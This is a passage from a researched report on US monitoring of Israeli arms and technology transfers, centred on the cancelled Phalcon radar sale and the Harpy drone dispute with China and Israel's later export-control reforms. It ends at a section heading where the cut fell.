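Washington knew even less about what happened to technology it had shared in other programs. In 1993 Congress's auditors found that no agency had "monitored or verified" Israel's promise not to pass on the sensitive American technology in its Arrow anti-missile program. From 1988 through 1992, the Commerce Department issued 1,508 licenses for sensitive dual-use equipment related to nuclear work, 880 of them for Israel. Israel usually had to promise not to use the equipment for weapons or re-export it without permission, but American officials made virtually no effort to check whether it kept those promises.

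### What Congress hears

Congress received 17 reports of violations from 1975 through 1993, fewer than one a year. Seven of them were about Israel. Two more notices about unauthorized Israeli transfers followed in January 1995. Duncan Clarke acknowledges that officials usually had good reasons for not reporting an allegation. For example, it might be false or unverified, or the breach might be minor. In other cases, a transfer appeared to be a secret operation that the United States had authorized.

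But officials also feared that members of Congress would retaliate if they accused Israel, and one complained that reports about Israel disappeared into "a black hole". Congress never moved to cut off arms or military aid to Israel over such a report. Presidents withheld some deliveries in 1981 and 1982 but usually resumed them quickly.

The seven reports are therefore a poor measure of Israel's share of all violations. They could overstate it, because Israel received so much American technology that it had unusually many chances to break the rules, or understate it, because officials were reluctant to accuse Israel.

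Reports are still rare, with the State Department reporting three violations from January 2019 through February 2025, although this count leaves out commercial sales. One involved poorly secured equipment, and the other two involved American vehicles held by a hostile armed group. State Department officials told GAO that they usually confirm a violation before considering whether to report it, although the law refers to violations that "may have occurred." One of the three files included a 1993 memorandum on how to handle such cases, but the officials GAO interviewed did not know it existed.

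### Monitoring today

The Pentagon's list of 158 incidents gives some idea of how possible violations are discovered now. American embassy officers detected many of them. Recipient governments reported 15, mostly involving lost, badly stored or modified equipment. The Pentagon or the State Department learned of 12 from the news or social media, and of only two through intelligence channels. The list is incomplete, so intelligence may have revealed more. Still, the list depends heavily on embassy officers' checks and on governments' willingness to report themselves, and a government that had deliberately sold American technology would be unlikely to do so.

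Officers also use their own judgment about what to report. A Defense Department official told GAO that officers might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. In one case, the Pentagon took more than a year to tell the State Department about a possible violation.

Of the 158 cases, 105 were closed, but for 73 of those the list contained no clear finding on whether a violation had occurred. Among the 53 open cases, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. One concerned an American military vehicle that had allegedly reached a terrorist organization, and the official responsible could not remember the report. Staff at one embassy who never heard back about their cases assumed that the State Department had found no violation.

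These gaps resemble what Funk described in 1992, when warnings also reached the State Department and went no further. The department can act when it confirms a violation. After one unauthorized transfer, it paused security assistance to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (December 2025) examined the most closely monitored weapons in Israel. Tanya Noury reported in Defense News that the Pentagon had records for 44 percent of these items in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the Gaza war. The public version of the audit does not identify the weapons.

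American officials could not carry out many of the required inspections during the war. The Jerusalem Post reported that the embassy office responsible was short-staffed, the State Department had restricted travel, and Israeli forces had already taken much of the equipment into the field. The office kept recording Israel's own notices of weapons used in combat. The auditors also faulted Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, and DSCA for not noticing the problem. Central Command agreed to an inspection of the embassy office, in person or remotely, in fiscal year 2026.

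The 44 percent figure does not mean that the other 56 percent of the weapons had disappeared, since Israeli forces could have fired some and still had others in use or storage. The auditors stressed that incomplete monitoring did not imply misuse by Israel, and they warned about regional adversaries obtaining the weapons, not about Israeli sales. But American officials could not rule out loss, capture or diversion for items without records. They already could not do so for almost a third of the items before the war, when the auditors considered the embassy office largely compliant.

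## The Phalcon radar: blocking the sale of an ally's own technology

American and Israeli officials disagreed about whose technology China had received in the Python and Patriot disputes, but not about the technology in the Phalcon, an Israeli airborne radar. American officials believed, and Israeli officials insisted, that it contained no US technology, according to *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000), written for the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Washington objected to the radar's capabilities and to China as the buyer, and Israel gave in and cancelled the sale in July 2000.

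### What the radar could do

An airborne early-warning system is a powerful radar carried by a large aircraft. The horizon blocks ground radars, so a low-flying plane can get close before they detect it. An antenna 65 feet above the sea can detect an aircraft skimming the waves at about 11 miles. An antenna at 30,000 feet can detect it at up to about 245 miles, much more than the width of the Taiwan Strait. Operators on board direct friendly fighters toward the targets they find, according to *China’s Massive Fleet Of Radar Planes And The Strategy Behind It*, a survey by the defense news site TWZ.

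In 1999 China had no airborne early warning aircraft, while Taiwan had four American-made Hawkeyes and expected two more in 2004. The Phalcon steers its beam electronically. In *PLA-AF Airborne Early Warning & Control Programs* (2007), the Australian defense analyst Carlo Kopp rated it a generation ahead of Taiwan's Hawkeyes. American officials feared that the Phalcon would shift the military balance in the Taiwan Strait toward China.

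The first plane alone would have changed less than this suggests. The Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* pointed out that one aircraft can be on duty only part of the time, and that China would have to train new crews and depend on Israel for maintenance. Four planes would have come much closer to continuous coverage.

### The contract

China began looking for a foreign radar system in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War had shown what a modern air force could do. A Chinese delegation that included the radar expert Wang Xiaomo recommended buying one abroad to get a working system quickly, while China developed its own. China approached Israel, Russia and Britain. The British company GEC-Marconi offered an older type of mechanically scanned radar, and China chose the Phalcon, made by a subsidiary of Israel Aircraft Industries.

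Kumaraswamy, a Middle East specialist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, dates the Israeli negotiations to about 1994, under Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, and the formal agreement to July 1996, under Benjamin Netanyahu. Russia was to supply Il-76 transport planes to carry the radar, and Netanyahu secured Russia's agreement when he visited Moscow in March 1997.

Most accounts describe a deal for four aircraft at about $250 million each, or $1 billion in all. According to TWZ, however, China ordered one plane in May 1997 and took an option on three more. FAS also reported an order for one, with possibly as many as eight to follow. Israel had probably made a firm commitment only on the first plane, which later allowed Israeli officials to suggest delivering it and freezing the rest.

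### When did Washington object?

The first aircraft landed in Israel on October 25, 1999, so that Israeli engineers could install the radar. Washington's opposition became public that autumn. Israelis complained that the United States had known about the deal for years and said nothing. The Jerusalem Center's *The Phalcon Sale to China* (2002), by the political scientist Jonathan Adelman, says that Israel first raised the sale with Washington in 1994 and that the Americans neither approved it nor objected.

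American officials denied this. The Pentagon said it had consistently opposed the sale since 1996, and a National Security Council spokesperson said the administration had raised it "regularly and repeatedly". An Israeli official partly supported the American account in JTA's *Barak Came to Talk Mideast Peace but China Sales Raised U.S. Tension*, acknowledging that Washington had expressed some concern early on but saying its opposition was now much stronger.

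That official's version is probably the closest to the truth. If the administration had been pressing hard since 1996, it is hard to explain why the State Department played down the sale in November 1999. Its spokesman, James Rubin, said the government had "no reason to believe" the radar contained US-controlled technology, and that American law therefore could not prohibit the sale. That week, officials said they had quietly asked Israel to cancel the additional planes, according to press reports in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 November, 1999* (1999). Washington demanded only later that Israel cancel the first plane too.

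Adelman attributes the change to relations between the United States and China. They were at their best in June 1998, when President Clinton visited Beijing, and Washington still tolerated the sale. Relations worsened after Israel had signed the contract but before it was due to deliver. In 1999 an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the American press reported many allegations of Chinese espionage. In March 2000 Taiwan elected a president from a party that favored independence.

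### Was any American technology involved?

Some American officials were less certain than Rubin. Clinton said at a press conference in late 1999 that he feared the sale might involve US technology. A Pentagon official told reporters that the United States had shared so many weapons with Israel that it was hard to separate the two countries' military technology. This was a general worry, and no official publicly identified an American component or document used in the radar.

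Israel's foreign minister, David Levy, said that his country had broken no law and had transferred no American technology or know-how, according to Al Bawaba's *Israel Tries to Calm US over AWACs Deal*. An Israeli official told JTA that Israel had informed Washington at the outset, though it had no duty to. On the public evidence, both legal claims were correct. The sale did not require an American license, and Israel had made no promise that Washington could enforce, so Washington had to find another way to stop it.

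### How Washington applied pressure

In early 2000, the Pentagon's spokesman said that Israeli sales to China were more likely to affect "very specific programs involving technology" than general American support, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Plans to Punish Israel for China Sales*. He would not say which programs.

Defense Secretary William Cohen went to Jerusalem on April 3 and said at a press conference with Prime Minister Ehud Barak that the United States did not support selling this type of technology to China because it could change the balance in the region. The US Department of Defense's *Press conference with Secretary Cohen and Prime Minister Barak in Jerusalem* (2000) records Barak's reply that Israel understood American sensitivity about China but was also aware of "our commitments in the contracts that we signed".

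Three days later Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott and four other senior senators wrote to Barak, implying that the sale could endanger a multibillion-dollar aid package that Israel wanted as part of a possible peace agreement with Syria. On April 11 Clinton urged Barak in person to cancel the sale and warned him that it could damage Israel's standing in the United States, an Israeli official told The Washington Times (2000).

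Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for foreign aid, proposed to hold back $250 million, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the sale did not threaten American security. The sum was about 9 percent of the $2.82 billion Clinton had requested for Israel. The administration opposed the idea. "We don't think it's appropriate to tie this issue to foreign aid," Rubin said in the US State Department's *Excerpt from the Daily Press Briefing* (2000). But a week earlier he had said that if Israel did not respond to American concerns, "it would have some effect".

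The Pentagon reportedly used Israel's need for American weapons as leverage. A senior Pentagon official told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that Israel's requests for new arms and advanced technology would face a "very harsh review", according to Al Bawaba's *US Delays Military Deals with Israel in Bid to Block China Sale* (2000).

Barak held out until July 11, the first day of the Camp David peace summit with the Palestinians, when he told Clinton that Israel would not complete the deal. Israel announced the decision the next day. According to Kumaraswamy, it came hours before Congress was to vote on suspending aid. Callahan then dropped his proposal.

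Flight International later reported that the United States had forced Israel to abandon the sale by threatening to cut $250 million in military aid. That explanation is probably too simple, because the contract was worth four times as much and Israel had far more to lose in future aid, weapons and political support. An Israeli official close to the issue, cited in *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* (Boese 2000), said the turning points were Cohen's visit and the growing opposition in Congress, including from longtime supporters of Israel.

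Cohen was in Beijing when Israel made its announcement. He told reporters there that it was "a decision, ultimately, that only Israel could make", according to USINFO's *Cohen July 13 Briefing on Talks with Chinese President* (2000). He was legally right, but Israel depended too heavily on the United States to have much choice.

### The arguments for and against the sale

Barak mainly argued that Israel had signed a contract and would lose credibility with its customers by breaking it. Israeli officials also worried that an angry China might sell more weapons to Israel's enemies.

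They also argued that China would buy from someone else, since British and French companies had competed for the original order. An official at a pro-Israel group said in JTA's *Israeli Arms Sale to China Sparks Harsh Words but Uncertain Impact* that Britain, France and Italy had sold or tried to sell China very similar technology. There is good evidence that Britain did. In 1996, the year of the Phalcon contract, the British company Racal sold China between six and eight airborne surveillance radars for $66 million, according to TWZ. The Chinese navy put them on its Y-8J patrol planes. The radars were less capable than the Phalcon, but the sale shows that China could find sellers among America's other allies.

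Rubin said that Washington objected to such sales "whomever the seller is", but it does not seem to have pressed Britain very hard in 2000. A British official told Boese that he knew of no direct American lobbying on the issue. There may have been little to lobby against by then, since the British manufacturer BAE Systems said it was not pursuing a deal.

Israel's deputy defense minister, Ephraim Sneh, accused the United States of double standards, saying it had assured Israel in the 1980s that the early-warning planes it was selling to Saudi Arabia were purely defensive. The comparison was an effective debating point, but it also supports the American position. Such planes can direct fighters in an attack as well as in defense, and Adelman lists the Saudi sale among the occasions when American interests clashed with Israel's. If Israel could worry about these planes in Saudi hands, the United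 States could reasonably worry about them in Chinese hands.

Some Israelis suspected that Washington wanted the Chinese arms market for American companies. Sneh complained that the United States had "brutally thrown Israel out" of other markets. The suspicion is weak in this case because the United States had halted its own military sales to China after 1989, so no American company could have taken over the order. Sneh's claim that the American presidential campaign had intensified the dispute is more plausible.

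Cohen's other argument appealed to Israel's own interests, warning that the technology could reach Israel's rivals in the Middle East through China. There was some precedent, since Clarke alleged that both China's version of the Python missile and its tanks with Western thermal sights had reached Iraq. But a few large radar planes are much harder to pass on unnoticed than missiles or sights. The more realistic danger was that China would learn from the radar and export its own system.

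### Compensation

Barak's spokesman at first said Israel would keep looking for ways to carry out the deal if circumstances changed. Israeli officials raised the matter with the new Bush administration, which refused to reconsider. In July 2001 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon wrote to President Jiang Zemin that the decision was final. China still hoped to get the first plane. In late 2001 Flight International reported that China wanted to use its improving relations with Washington to get the American objection lifted.

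Most accounts say China had already paid about $200 million, although FlightGlobal put the figure at $80 million when Israel cancelled. In December 2001 China claimed as much as $2 billion. On March 13, 2002, Israel agreed to pay $350 million, which would be $150 million more than a $200 million refund. A figure of $75 million also circulated, but Kumaraswamy traces it to a newspaper article from that January, before the settlement.

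Israel Aircraft Industries had expected the United States, which wanted the sale cancelled, to help with the cost of cancelling it. According to an interview with a retiring Israeli defense official in Barzilai (2001), *A very bright new "Horizon". Soon the launch*, Washington refused, which left Israel to pay.

Russian pilots flew the aircraft to China in June 2002. Israel Aircraft Industries had first removed all Israeli systems, components and markings, according to Globes' *IAI returns Phalcon to China without AWACS system* (2002).

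Washington also wanted to review future Israeli arms sales before Israel signed the contracts. In August 2000 the two governments began talks that reportedly covered American vetting of sales to China, India, Pakistan and Russia. An American official told JTA that the plan would give Washington more influence while cutting the number of countries whose purchases it reviewed from 27 to four. Kumaraswamy concluded that Israel had in effect accepted an American veto, but the two countries were soon in another dispute, over Israel's Harpy drones.

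### The KJ-2000: what the veto achieved

In 2001 Israel's defense ministry still called the American opposition a "mistake", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China*. The ministry predicted that China would buy a similar system elsewhere, perhaps from Russia or France, or build one itself. In November 2000 China discussed buying up to five Russian early-warning planes, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Seeks Airborne Radar From Russia* (2000), but it eventually built its own.

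The aircraft Israel returned became the prototype of the Chinese KJ-2000. Engineers in Xi'an rebuilt it and installed a Chinese radar, and it first flew in November 2003. The air force received its first two KJ-2000s in 2005 and declared the type operational in December 2007.

How long the cancellation delayed China is uncertain, because accounts differ on how close the first Phalcon was to completion. If Israel had delivered it in 2001 and China had taken two years to put it into service, about as long as it took with the KJ-2000, China would have had a working plane in 2003. On that assumption, the cancellation delayed China by about four years. With faster training, the delay might have been closer to six. Kopp called the cancellation a "significant setback" for the Chinese air force.

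The delay did not last. China built only four KJ-2000s because it could not get more Il-76s, a shortage that could also have limited a Phalcon fleet. But it then put smaller radars on Chinese-built turboprops, and by TWZ's count it has at least 60 early-warning planes, far more than the United States. The KJ-3000, a successor to the KJ-2000, has been in flight tests since late 2024, according to Janes.

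The veto may have strengthened China's own industry. TWZ cites reports that a presidential order gave the KJ-2000 project substantial resources after Israel withdrew. But China had planned to develop its own system all along, so the cancellation probably only made that work more urgent. The cancellation also removed a possible source of influence over China, which would have relied on Israel to maintain the Phalcon.

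Kopp thinks the Israeli Phalcon probably influenced the radar on China's KJ-2000, which has three fixed antennas arranged in a triangle inside a dome. He notes that the Chinese military had had "considerable exposure" to the Israeli design and that the necessary transistors were commercially available, but he considers it speculation that China cloned the Phalcon. The shape alone proves little, because three fixed antennas, each covering a third of the circle, are an obvious way to see in every direction.

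In May 1999, a congressional committee reported that Israel was providing technology to help China develop early-warning aircraft. The committee may have been referring to the Phalcon deal, which was still going ahead at the time, so its report is not evidence that Israel helped with the KJ-2000 after 2000. China very likely learned something useful from years of negotiating over the radar's specifications, and it kept that knowledge after Israel stripped the plane. But there is no public evidence that Israeli designs or components went into the Chinese radar.

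### The same radar for India

In March 2004 Israel signed a $1.1 billion contract to supply India with three Phalcons, also mounted on Russian-built aircraft. Washington had earlier asked the two countries to wait because it feared provoking Pakistan. It dropped its objections in 2002 as relations between India and Pakistan improved, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel, India Sign Major Arms Deal*.

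The radar was the same, so the buyer explains why Washington blocked the sale to China and approved the one to India. Washington did not oppose all exports of the Phalcon, which Israel had earlier sold to Chile. Kumaraswamy suggests that Washington could have approved the Indian sale to compensate Israel for losing the Chinese one. The Indian contract was large enough to replace it, but he offers no direct evidence of such a bargain, and the easing of tension in South Asia is enough to explain the approval.

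Pakistan said the sale would worsen its military disadvantage and that it would look for ways to reduce the effect. It later bought four early-warning planes from China. These used a different radar from the KJ-2000's, but China had become an exporter of such aircraft within about a decade of losing the Phalcon.

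## The Harpy drones: repairs, sanctions and the 2005 agreement

Washington stopped the Phalcon sale before Israel had delivered a radar, but the next dispute concerned a weapon China already owned. China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out and strikes radars, in the 1990s and sent parts back to Israel for work in 2004. American officials suspected that Israel would add better sensors. They withheld military cooperation until Israel signed an agreement on future arms exports and began to change its licensing system.

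### The drone and the original sale

A Harpy takes off from a ground launcher, flies to a chosen area and circles until its sensor detects a radar signal. It then dives at the radar and explodes. Its range of about 500 kilometers is enough to cross the Taiwan Strait and search the other side. FlightGlobal noted that an ordinary anti-radar missile has a predictable speed and direction of approach. But a Harpy can stay in the air for hours, so radar crews cannot easily tell when it is safe to switch on their radars.

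Yitzhak Shichor, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, writes in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005) that Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 Harpies by 1999. He puts the total price at $55 million to $70 million, less than a third of the price of one Phalcon.

Israel told Washington about the sale. Shichor writes that the Americans were upset but did not explicitly object. Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal* cites sources in Washington who said the United States had consented, though one said it did so with gritted teeth. On either account, Israel had reason to think the matter was settled.

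In July 2002, The Washington Times reported that several Harpies had appeared in a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In June 2004, a commission that advises Congress on China called the drones a significant threat to command centers on Taiwan and to American forces in the region.

### Repair or upgrade?

The sale of a complex weapon usually includes spare parts and overhauls for years after delivery. This gives the seller repeated chances to improve the weapon and brings parts of it back to the seller's country, where a third government can try to have them held.

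In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts, and the parts probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. Some accounts say China returned whole drones, but Shichor believed most or all stayed in China. By December 2004 the Pentagon had concluded that Israel was planning an upgrade. It demanded that Israel stop the work and confiscate the parts, which belonged to China.

Israel maintained that it was only repairing the drones under the original contract. The United States replied that an upgrade was a separate deal. After the Phalcon dispute, Israel had agreed to report such deals, and in January 2003 it had suspended all negotiations on arms exports to China at Washington's request. Shichor says Israel informed Washington about the spare parts, but Globes' sources said it had not told the Pentagon because it assumed that the earlier approval covered them. Both accounts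 could be right if Israel mentioned the parts to some officials without explaining what they would do.

Israel probably planned some kind of upgrade. Flight International reported, citing American sources, that China had signed a contract for one in 2003. Israel's defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, spoke in March 2005 of "the fate of the upgrade", which is hard to reconcile with a simple repair.

It is less clear what the upgrade included. Radar crews could defend against the original Harpy by switching off their radar, and American officials feared that the upgrade would add sensors that could find it even then. Flight International described a newer Israeli model of the Harpy with a second, electro-optical sensor, which would let the drone search for its target visually as well as by its radar signal. A datalink would let controllers assign targets during the flight. But no public document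 shows that Israel had agreed to put these features into China's drones.

If the work on the drones enabled them to find radars that were not transmitting, the American argument was the stronger one, because accepting the sale of a drone that follows radar signals does not imply accepting this added capability.

### Was any part American?

Flight International reported that the Harpy contained no US-produced subsystems, and Shichor wrote that it contained no American technology. The original sale was therefore not a diversion.

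American officials argued that the planned upgrade used new technology that the United States had shared with Israel, according to FlightGlobal. If so, Israel would probably have needed American consent, and the dispute would have been about law as well as policy. But no official publicly identified the technology. Shichor claimed only that the Pentagon must have worried about China learning from joint American-Israeli work on a still more advanced model.

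### How the pressure grew

In December 2004 a Pentagon delegation cancelled a visit to Israel. It had asked not to meet Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, and the ministry had refused. Under Secretary of Defense Douglas Feith reportedly believed that Yaron had misled him about the Harpy work. Israel's Channel 2 reported that Feith wanted Yaron dismissed, which the Pentagon denied.

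Mofaz went to Washington in March 2005, mainly to discuss China. He backed Yaron in public but did not take him along, and chose a former air force commander, Herzl Bodinger, to represent Israel in the Harpy talks. That month he also warned the heads of about 50 Israeli defense companies that they needed written permission to negotiate with Chinese customers or even to visit China.

In April the Pentagon stopped sharing some information with Israel about the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led project in which Israel was a partner. It still intended to sell Israel the finished plane, according to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*. The suspension was partly a penalty, but the Pentagon also said it was not comfortable sharing certain technology until the two sides settled the dispute.

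In May, the House of Representatives passed a defense bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from a company that transferred arms to China.

On June 13 *Haaretz* reported that Washington had demanded details of more than 60 recent Israeli deals with China and that cooperation on high-tech equipment for ground troops had been halted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. AFP's version, in SpaceWar's *US Raises Concerns About Israeli Military Sales To China* (2005), was "more than 60 percent" of recent deals, probably a misreading. The figure of 60 matches Evron's count for the years up to 2000, so Washington may have wanted a history of the whole trade.

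Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and Mofaz signed an agreement on August 12, and their ministries announced it on August 16. The Pentagon did not immediately restore full cooperation. By autumn Israel had apologized publicly and removed several senior defense officials, and Yaron had retired, but American officials were still waiting for new export legislation, according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*.

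China reacted much more mildly than it had to the cancellation of the Phalcon sale. A Chinese diplomat in Tel Aviv, Lu Jing, told The Jerusalem Post that Beijing had learned that the earlier cancellation was not only Israel's fault. China also had less to lose, because it already had the drones.

### Did the parts go back to China?

Reports from 2005 contradict one another about what would happen to the drones. In May, *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, described a compromise under which Israel would not upgrade the drones and Washington would drop its demand for confiscation, which suggests that China could have had its drones back. The article relied on a newsletter that had quoted an unnamed Chinese source, and an Israeli source would confirm only "the general direction".

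On June 26 *Haaretz* reported that Israel would keep the parts and expected to pay compensation. FlightGlobal, summarizing an earlier *Haaretz* article, wrote that Israel Aircraft Industries had already supplied the drones to China against American wishes. In August an expert in Washington said that Israel would first have to end the Harpy deal and was still negotiating compensation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*.

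The reports from May and late June both describe proposals, and the terms may have changed between them. FlightGlobal may have confused the disputed work with the original delivery, although according to most accounts Washington had accepted that delivery. Israel very probably abandoned the upgrade, but the public record does not show whether it kept the old parts or sent them back.

### Was it a personal feud?

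In January 2005 an unnamed Israeli defense analyst told Globes that the affair was about "a few small, unimportant spare parts", and that a personal grudge had inflated it. He did not name the people involved, but Israeli press reports suggested they were Feith and Yaron. Feith was one of Israel's strongest supporters in the Pentagon, so he may well have taken it badly if he thought Yaron had deceived him. The refusal to meet Yaron also closed the channel the two ministries would normally have used to settle a disagreement over spare parts.

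The analyst expected the anger to fade within about six weeks and said that cooperation was unaffected, but the Pentagon suspended F-35 information sharing three months later. The restrictions remained even after Feith left office that summer and Yaron retired soon afterward.

Feith said the dispute was about policy. The Bush administration was also pressing the European Union to keep its arms embargo on China. European officials had reportedly pointed to Israel's sales, and the Americans had assured them that Washington would not favor Israel. Even without the feud, the administration would have found it awkward to let the upgrade go ahead.

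Israel had also failed to notice how much American attitudes had hardened. Derek Mitchell, a former Pentagon official responsible for China, said that earlier Israeli re-exports of equipment built with American technology had caused some concern but led to little action. The feud probably made the dispute more bitter and may have prolonged it, but it is unlikely to have caused it.

### What Israel agreed to

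The agreement is classified. In their joint statement, which appears in *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), the two ministries said only that it would remedy past problems and begin to restore confidence. Israel's ambassador, Daniel Ayalon, said the agreement's main principle was "mutual consultation".

The Arms Control Association reported that the 2005 agreement set broad rules for Israeli arms sales to sensitive countries, especially China. Israel had wanted an agreement that covered only China. Israel would also follow parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement without joining it. Through this voluntary system, 34 countries then coordinated export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods.

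Accounts conflict on whether Washington gained a veto. Two Pentagon spokesmen said it had not, and the Arms Control Association reported that Israeli officials had not promised to notify the United States in advance or seek its approval. Evron, who relies on Israeli press reports and interviews, writes that Washington required a memorandum making American approval necessary for any defense or dual-use export to China.

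Perhaps the spokesmen were describing the agreement's formal terms and Evron was describing how it came to work. He reports that some exports did need American approval, which could take so long that deals fell through. Israel's list of technologies barred from China was also longer than the American one.

Israel had good reason to be cautious, because the Pentagon was restoring joint projects gradually, as Israel carried out its promises. According to Evron, Israel's Defense Ministry became stricter than Washington, and stopped Israeli companies from supplying security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics even though Western companies did a great deal of business there. The United States had something close to a veto over Israel's military sales to China, whatever the agreement's wording.

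The arrangement lost Israel influence over China as well as sales. In the 1980s, Israel had persuaded China to stop sending ballistic missiles to Arab countries and had ended its own arms sales to Taiwan in return. Evron argues that, without the arms trade, Israel had no substantial means of influencing China's conduct in the Middle East.

### The new law and licensing agency

American officials blamed both the Phalcon and Harpy disputes on the Defense Ministry's control of export licensing. The ministry still left licensing to the unit that promoted arms sales.

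In mid-2006 Israel's defense ministry moved export licensing to a separate body, now the Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA). *Defense Export Control in 2007* (Eilam, 2007) linked the change directly to the "serious rift" with the United States over China. Parliament passed the Defense Export Control Law in 2007, and it took effect at the end of that year.

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) covers know-how and services as well as equipment, and lists foreign relations and international obligations among the reasons for control. According to Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law* (2007), the law also applies to brokers who live in Israel but trade in foreign goods, and gives the Foreign Ministry a part in every stage of the licensing review.

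If the Foreign Ministry objects to an export, the case is discussed between ministries or at a higher level. This process could have mattered for the Harpy, since diplomats might have warned how Washington would react.

The Economy Ministry licenses most dual-use goods for civilian customers. But if officials suspect that an item bound for China is on the list agreed with the United States, they forward the application to the Defense Ministry.

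The reform has two limits. DECA is still part of the Defense Ministry, which has an interest in a healthy arms industry. According to Evron, the restrictions on China also go further than the law requires. They therefore rest largely on government policy and a classified agreement, which ministers could change more easily than a statute.

### Has it held?

Evron writes that Israel ended its defense trade with China in 2005. None of the later cases described here involved a major weapon that the government had agreed to sell to China, but the new system missed some transfers.

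The first concerned miniature coolers made by the Israeli company Ricor. They keep heat-seeking sensors cold enough to work. DECA licensed a sale to a French firm, which built the coolers into an electro-optical system. American intelligence agents later traced that system to China. DECA's head, Meir Shalit, resigned in December 2013 after a joint American-Israeli investigation. Israeli sources blamed poor end-use monitoring, and a Defense Ministry official called it an "unintentional, procedural lapse", according to Aero Defence News' *Israel Replaces Export Control Chief After Tech Transfer to China* (2014).

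According to Israel National News, the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* gave a harsher version, in which American investigators found that Shalit had approved the transfer. The two accounts may differ over whether he approved the licensed sale to France or the onward transfer to China. The first account is more plausible, because American officials reportedly encouraged him to stay in his job.

Sources also disagree about whether the coolers were even partly American. Aero Defence News calls them Israeli subsystems, while StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2014) maintains that they contained some American technology and that the French resale broke American law. In either case, Israel had licensed a sale to a friendly country and lost track of the goods, a problem Washington had long had with Israel. American intelligence found the coolers.

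The Algemeiner (2013) reported that Israeli manufacturers were meanwhile pressing for looser rules so that they could sell China more dual-use technology and older military equipment, such as previous-generation drones. They argued that China could buy these freely elsewhere.

A more serious case became public in February 2021, when Israel's domestic security service, the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet), announced that it had investigated more than 20 Israelis, some of them former defense industry employees, on suspicion of making armed cruise missiles for an unnamed Asian country. The suspects took instructions from people linked to that country and hid where the missiles were going, according to the agency's *Joint ISA-Israel Police Investigation* (2021).

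In December 2021 prosecutors named the country as China and said they intended to charge 10 people and three companies. They alleged that a drone entrepreneur had arranged the deal with Chinese firms competing to supply the Chinese military. The suspects allegedly built dozens of missiles, tested them in Israel near people's homes and shipped them secretly to China for millions of dollars. Prosecutors said the Chinese military did not use the missiles, according to *Israeli defense firms suspected of illegally exporting missiles to China* (Diaz and Cohen, 2021).

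The same entrepreneur had been investigated in 2006 for allegedly trying to sell drones to China without a permit. The missiles used a more advanced version of the technology in that case, according to The Times of Israel's *10 Israelis set to be indicted for illegally exporting missiles to China*. No court had ruled on the allegations, and the suspects were still entitled to a hearing before any indictment.

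If the allegations are true, they show the limits of licensing, since people who never apply for a license can build and ship weapons for some time before anyone stops them. They do not show that the Israeli government broke its agreement with Washington. Ministers had approved secret arms sales to China in the late 1970s, but in this case the state was preparing to prosecute people over an alleged sale.

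The 2005 agreement also left most civilian trade unrestricted. Evron reports that Israeli companies sometimes gave Chinese customers their products' source code to win a contract. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei began running a development center in Israel through a local firm founded in 2009, and tried to recruit engineers from the Israeli offices of competitors such as the American company Cisco. Knowledge gained in these ways could have military uses even though no arms were sold.

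Israel has more recently begun to ease its defense export controls in general. At DECA's 16th annual conference, the Defense Ministry promised fewer policy constraints and faster licensing, according to Israel National News' *Defense Export Controls Agency Conference*. The stated aim is to reach more markets, but nothing in the announced measures suggests that China is one of them.

### China's own Harpy

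Shichor predicted in 2005 that China would soon develop a drone similar to the Harpy, if it had not already. In 2017 a Chinese state company displayed a model of one, the ASN-301, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Rojkes Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, called it a near-copy.

| | Harpy | ASN-301 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 135 kg | 135 kg |
| Length | 2.7 m | 2.5 m |
| Top speed | 180 km/h | 220 km/h |
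| Range | 500 km | 288 km |

Both drones have triangular wings and a propeller at the back, and take off from containers on a truck. They weigh the same and have very similar shapes, so Chinese engineers probably worked from the Harpies they had, although the differences in speed and range show that they did not copy the drone exactly. China had owned Harpies since the 1990s, so confiscating a few parts in 2005 could not have prevented its engineers from using them as a model.

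Blocking the upgrade may still have denied China a camera for finding radars that have gone silent. The manufacturer says the ASN-301 has a device that homes in on radar signals but does not mention such a camera. This is only weak evidence about what the Chinese military itself has, because countries often export simpler versions of their weapons.

Mandal's *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise* reports that Chinese state television later showed a live-fire test of a similar truck-launched drone, possibly an updated ASN-301. The unit that fired it belonged to the Eastern Theater Command, whose area includes the coast facing Taiwan.

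## Leaks through an ally's companies, scientists and spies

Israel's government approved the original Phalcon and Harpy sales, so Washington could pressure the ministers responsible. Pressure is less useful when a company or an individual passes technology on without the government's knowledge, because the ministers may believe they are keeping their promises.

### The Quebec Agreement and a visit to Paris

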